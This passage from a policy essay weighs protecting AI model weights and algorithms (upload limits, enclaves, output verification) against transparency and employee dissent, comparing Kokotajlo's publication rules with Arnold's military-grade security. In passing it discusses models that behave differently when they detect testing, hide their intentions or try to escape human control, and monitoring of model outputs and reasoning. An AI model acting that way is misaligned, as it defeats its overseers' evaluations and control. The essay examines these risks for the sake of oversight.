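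The main drawback of the approach is how little data the link can carry. At 10 kilobytes a second, it would carry roughly 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) of plain text each second. This might be enough for a research team, but it is far too little for a chatbot with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the approach works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs a company needs to send out. This is more plausible for the kind of company they have in mind, which uses its best model mostly to automate its own research.

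Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests a way to loosen this constraint. Copies of a weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, would predict the strong model's output at both ends of the link, so the link would carry only the corrections. In the post's optimistic case, each token would take a tenth of a bit, and 10 kilobytes a second would be enough for 800,000 tokens a second. The author, who is not a security expert, saw about a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60 per cent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

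A thief might also hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking how likely the real model was to have produced each token, which limits how much stolen data the answers could contain. Neither this check nor a bandwidth limit would stop an intruder from using the model on the developer's own machines, or an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk. Preventing disk theft requires guards and searches, but these need to cover only the people who go near the machines.

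We have little experience of how well these measures work against a determined state. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, but spies who had stolen weights would have kept it secret.

### What enclaves would change for staff

If a company can protect its weights mainly with hardware, it has less reason to watch what most of its staff say. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company might protect its weights at level 4, against leading intelligence services, but its algorithmic secrets only at level 2, against opportunistic professional hackers. Its staff would then not face the social media reviews and the rules on reporting relationships that come with level 4 protection for algorithmic secrets.

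The SL5 draft offers a similar choice for buildings. A company that wants to stop only the theft of weights and encryption keys has to follow fewer of the government's rules for secure rooms than one that also wants to stop sabotage and the theft of algorithms. But the draft still puts every employee in a sensitivity tier, and it counts research that could help a rival as an asset to protect. Enclaves would make lighter personnel rules possible, but the company would still have to choose to adopt those rules.

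Enclaves could also make a safety researcher's work harder. The draft bans interactive coding inside them and requires every program to be tested and digitally signed before it runs. A researcher who suspects that a model behaves well only during tests could not run a series of quick experiments on its weights. The draft also suggests saving bandwidth by removing the model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, but that reasoning may be the best evidence that a model is deceiving its users. Redwood Research's post proposes that the company store all outputs in the data centre for later inspection and have another AI monitor them. Safety staff would need a right to read that archive, or the bandwidth limit would unintentionally hide evidence from them.

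### What an hour's conversation can give away

Bandwidth limits don't protect algorithmic secrets. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner reports that people at quantitative trading firms told him they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor. He thinks many AI secrets are just as easy to pass on. An hour of speech is about 9,000 words, or some 50 kilobytes of text, which would cross the link in the example in five seconds. Participants in RAND's workshop said that the attention mechanism, a central idea in modern language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

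The most serious problem with protecting weights strictly and speech loosely is that a useful safety complaint may contain technical secrets. Suppose an engineer believes a new training method is teaching a model to hide its intentions. To convince an expert, she has to explain what the method rewards, and a rival could copy the method from her explanation.

Aschenbrenner adds that the trading firms keep their secrets anyway. This suggests that a private company can protect such secrets from commercial rivals. It is weaker evidence that a company could protect them from intelligence services, which can blackmail people and spend years on a single target.

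The engineer could often split her complaint into an open part and a restricted annex. The open part would describe what the model did, which decision she objects to and why the two are connected. It might state that the model behaved differently in 40 of 200 trials when it had clues that someone was testing it, that the safety case relies on those trials, and that managers intend to go ahead. It would refer to the training method only as "method A", and the annex would explain the method. Two colleagues with access to method A could read the annex and add a signed statement that it supports her claim. Outsiders would then have more evidence than one anonymous person's worry.

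Splitting works best when the danger shows up in a model's behaviour, but it fails when the training method itself is the danger. If a company has started training its model to reason in a form that people cannot read, one sentence is enough to warn the public, but rivals would learn from the same sentence what the company is doing and that it thinks the idea is worth pursuing. Replacing the method with a code name would remove the warning.

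A complaint about a capability can fail in a similar way. An engineer who warned that a model could break a common cipher would give every intelligence service a reason to look for the weakness, even if she left out the mathematics.

She may also be unable to tell which details are sensitive. Someone who has worked on a project for two years no longer notices which of its habits are unusual, and someone outside a compartment may not know that a phrase refers to anything secret. A security reviewer could read the open part first, but this would bring back the delays and conflicts of interest of prepublication review. A project could reduce both by giving the reviewer a two-day deadline, a written list of protected methods and no power to remove anything else. Even then, a small company might struggle to find a reviewer who understood the methods and did not work for the managers being criticized.

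Before Leo Szilard organised the 1945 petition against using the atomic bomb without warning, he was the best-known advocate of secrecy among American physicists. In 1939 and 1940 he urged colleagues not to publish their work on nuclear fission, in case German scientists used it. His petition raised his concern without explaining how to build a bomb, but it did reveal that the bomb existed, which was still one of the most closely guarded facts of the war.

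### Kokotajlo's publication rules

Daniel Kokotajlo would end the secrecy around capabilities and safety arguments, and keep the weights away from terrorists. In his 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, he suggests that chief executives first promise not to train artificial general intelligence in secret. Companies would then accept four commitments, voluntarily or under government rules:

- Once its models reach certain benchmark scores, the company publishes its best internal results on every capability of interest.
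- At least 10,000 outside researchers get closely monitored access to every model the company still uses internally.
- The company publishes its safety case, keeps it up to date and invites comments.
- Employees may post their opinions of the safety case, including criticism, without showing them to the company first.

The last commitment does the most for dissent, but it depends on the others. If the safety case is public, an employee can point to a paragraph and explain why the evidence does not support it, often without revealing anything new. If thousands of outsiders can test the model, some may find the same problem, and the employee would no longer be the only person who has seen it. Kokotajlo thinks this could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety case. He concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, though it would hear from many more people.

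An employee might still reveal a training method in a careless post. Kokotajlo would remove the pre-publication check, but a company could presumably enforce its confidentiality agreements afterwards. The threat of enforcement would deter most people, but enforcement would not recover a secret that had already been revealed.

Ten thousand testers would also create a risk of distillation attacks, in which someone trains a similar model on the outputs of a developer's model without access to its weights. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Brundage describes these attacks as hard to prevent without making the product less useful. Kokotajlo's monitoring would help, especially if it limited how much text each researcher could collect.

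Other writers have since proposed more openness. Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that auditors cannot yet verify companies' safety claims cleanly, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If she is right, an auditor's private approval is a poor substitute for publishing the evidence. Patel proposed in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that a company be forbidden to use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for 90 days, which would make it hard for the company to conceal what its best model can do.

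Kokotajlo's own group went further in July 2026 with *Plan A*. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *Total research transparency would be nice*, the plan would let everyone see almost anything an AI researcher could see, including training code and model designs. This would expose the algorithmic secrets that the 2025 commitments leave protected, but the plan assumes an arms-control agreement in which the United States and China regulate advanced AI together. Without such an agreement, a company that opened its research would give its methods to rivals and get nothing in return.

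### Arnold's case for military-grade security

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an article for the national security site War on the Rocks. Arnold has published books on whistleblowers and on excessive government secrecy, but he is not the Arnold who wrote about AI whistleblowers with Bullock. The article responds to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to legally require developers to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold says he values transparency deeply, but he thinks it cannot protect a company from Chinese spies and saboteurs.

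He would sort models by risk and leave low-risk ones unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would have to be open about safety and submit to evaluations, while the state enforced secrecy for especially sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms. For high-risk models he wants government-audited data centres, federal vetting and clearances for staff, and a new form of classification that would make the models and the techniques behind them state secrets. He thinks a full Manhattan Project may be unnecessary.

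Arnold's middle tier roughly matches the division between methods and safety concerns. The top tier is much less clear, because the article leaves open whether a test result counts as part of a secret model or as evidence the public should see. It also includes no way for staff in that tier to object. Arnold would assign models to the top tier partly by their capacity for autonomous decisions and strategic planning, and by whether they keep their goals when someone tries to change them. These properties most worry safety researchers, so secrecy would be strictest for the models whose staff have the most to warn about.

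### What rivals already know

Both men think China already knows a great deal. Kokotajlo expects its government to learn about any secret project through spying and hacking, as Stalin learned more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did, so he thinks secrecy mostly keeps the public ignorant. Arnold, relying on a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, believes Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important secrets, including weights and model designs. He concludes that companies must stop the theft before they build something more powerful.

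These conclusions are partly compatible. Arnold mostly wants to protect weights and methods, and Kokotajlo mostly wants to publish capabilities and safety arguments. A project could put its weights in enclaves, restrict a short list of methods and still publish its test scores.

But the two plans interfere with each other. Kokotajlo argues that publishing does little harm because spies will find out anyway. If Arnold's security worked, spies would find out less on their own and would learn more from each published score. Kokotajlo could answer that a safety case still does little to help anyone build a model faster. That is probably true of an argument about why a model is under control, but less true of a detailed account of how the company trained it.

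They also have different adversaries in mind. A major intelligence service may already know that a model can help design a pathogen, but a terrorist group probably does not, and a public list of scores would show the group which model to target. Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner. He thinks officials and company leaders tend to exaggerate this danger, and they have an interest in doing so.

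Publication might also make rivals try harder, though Kokotajlo expects them to race regardless. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that China's leaders had not yet grasped how much AI would matter, and called this a "saving grace" for American security. If he was right, a public record of a model automating AI research could have convinced them. That risk is probably smaller now. By September 2026, as Cotra notes, prominent people in the industry were openly calling for slower development because they feared losing control of AI, so a foreign government could learn that the technology was powerful without seeing published scores.

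Arnold counts the harm from stolen secrets but not the harm from mistakes that outsiders might have caught. Brundage points out that when research is compartmentalized, fewer people see each problem, presumably including safety problems. Kokotajlo's figure of 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower is only a guess, and many of the extra people would repeat one another's work. Even so, under his rules the researcher who doubts the safety case could post her objection the same evening, and thousands of people could test it in the three weeks before the model started work. Under Arnold's top tier, she might first have to ask a lawyer whether posting it would be a crime.
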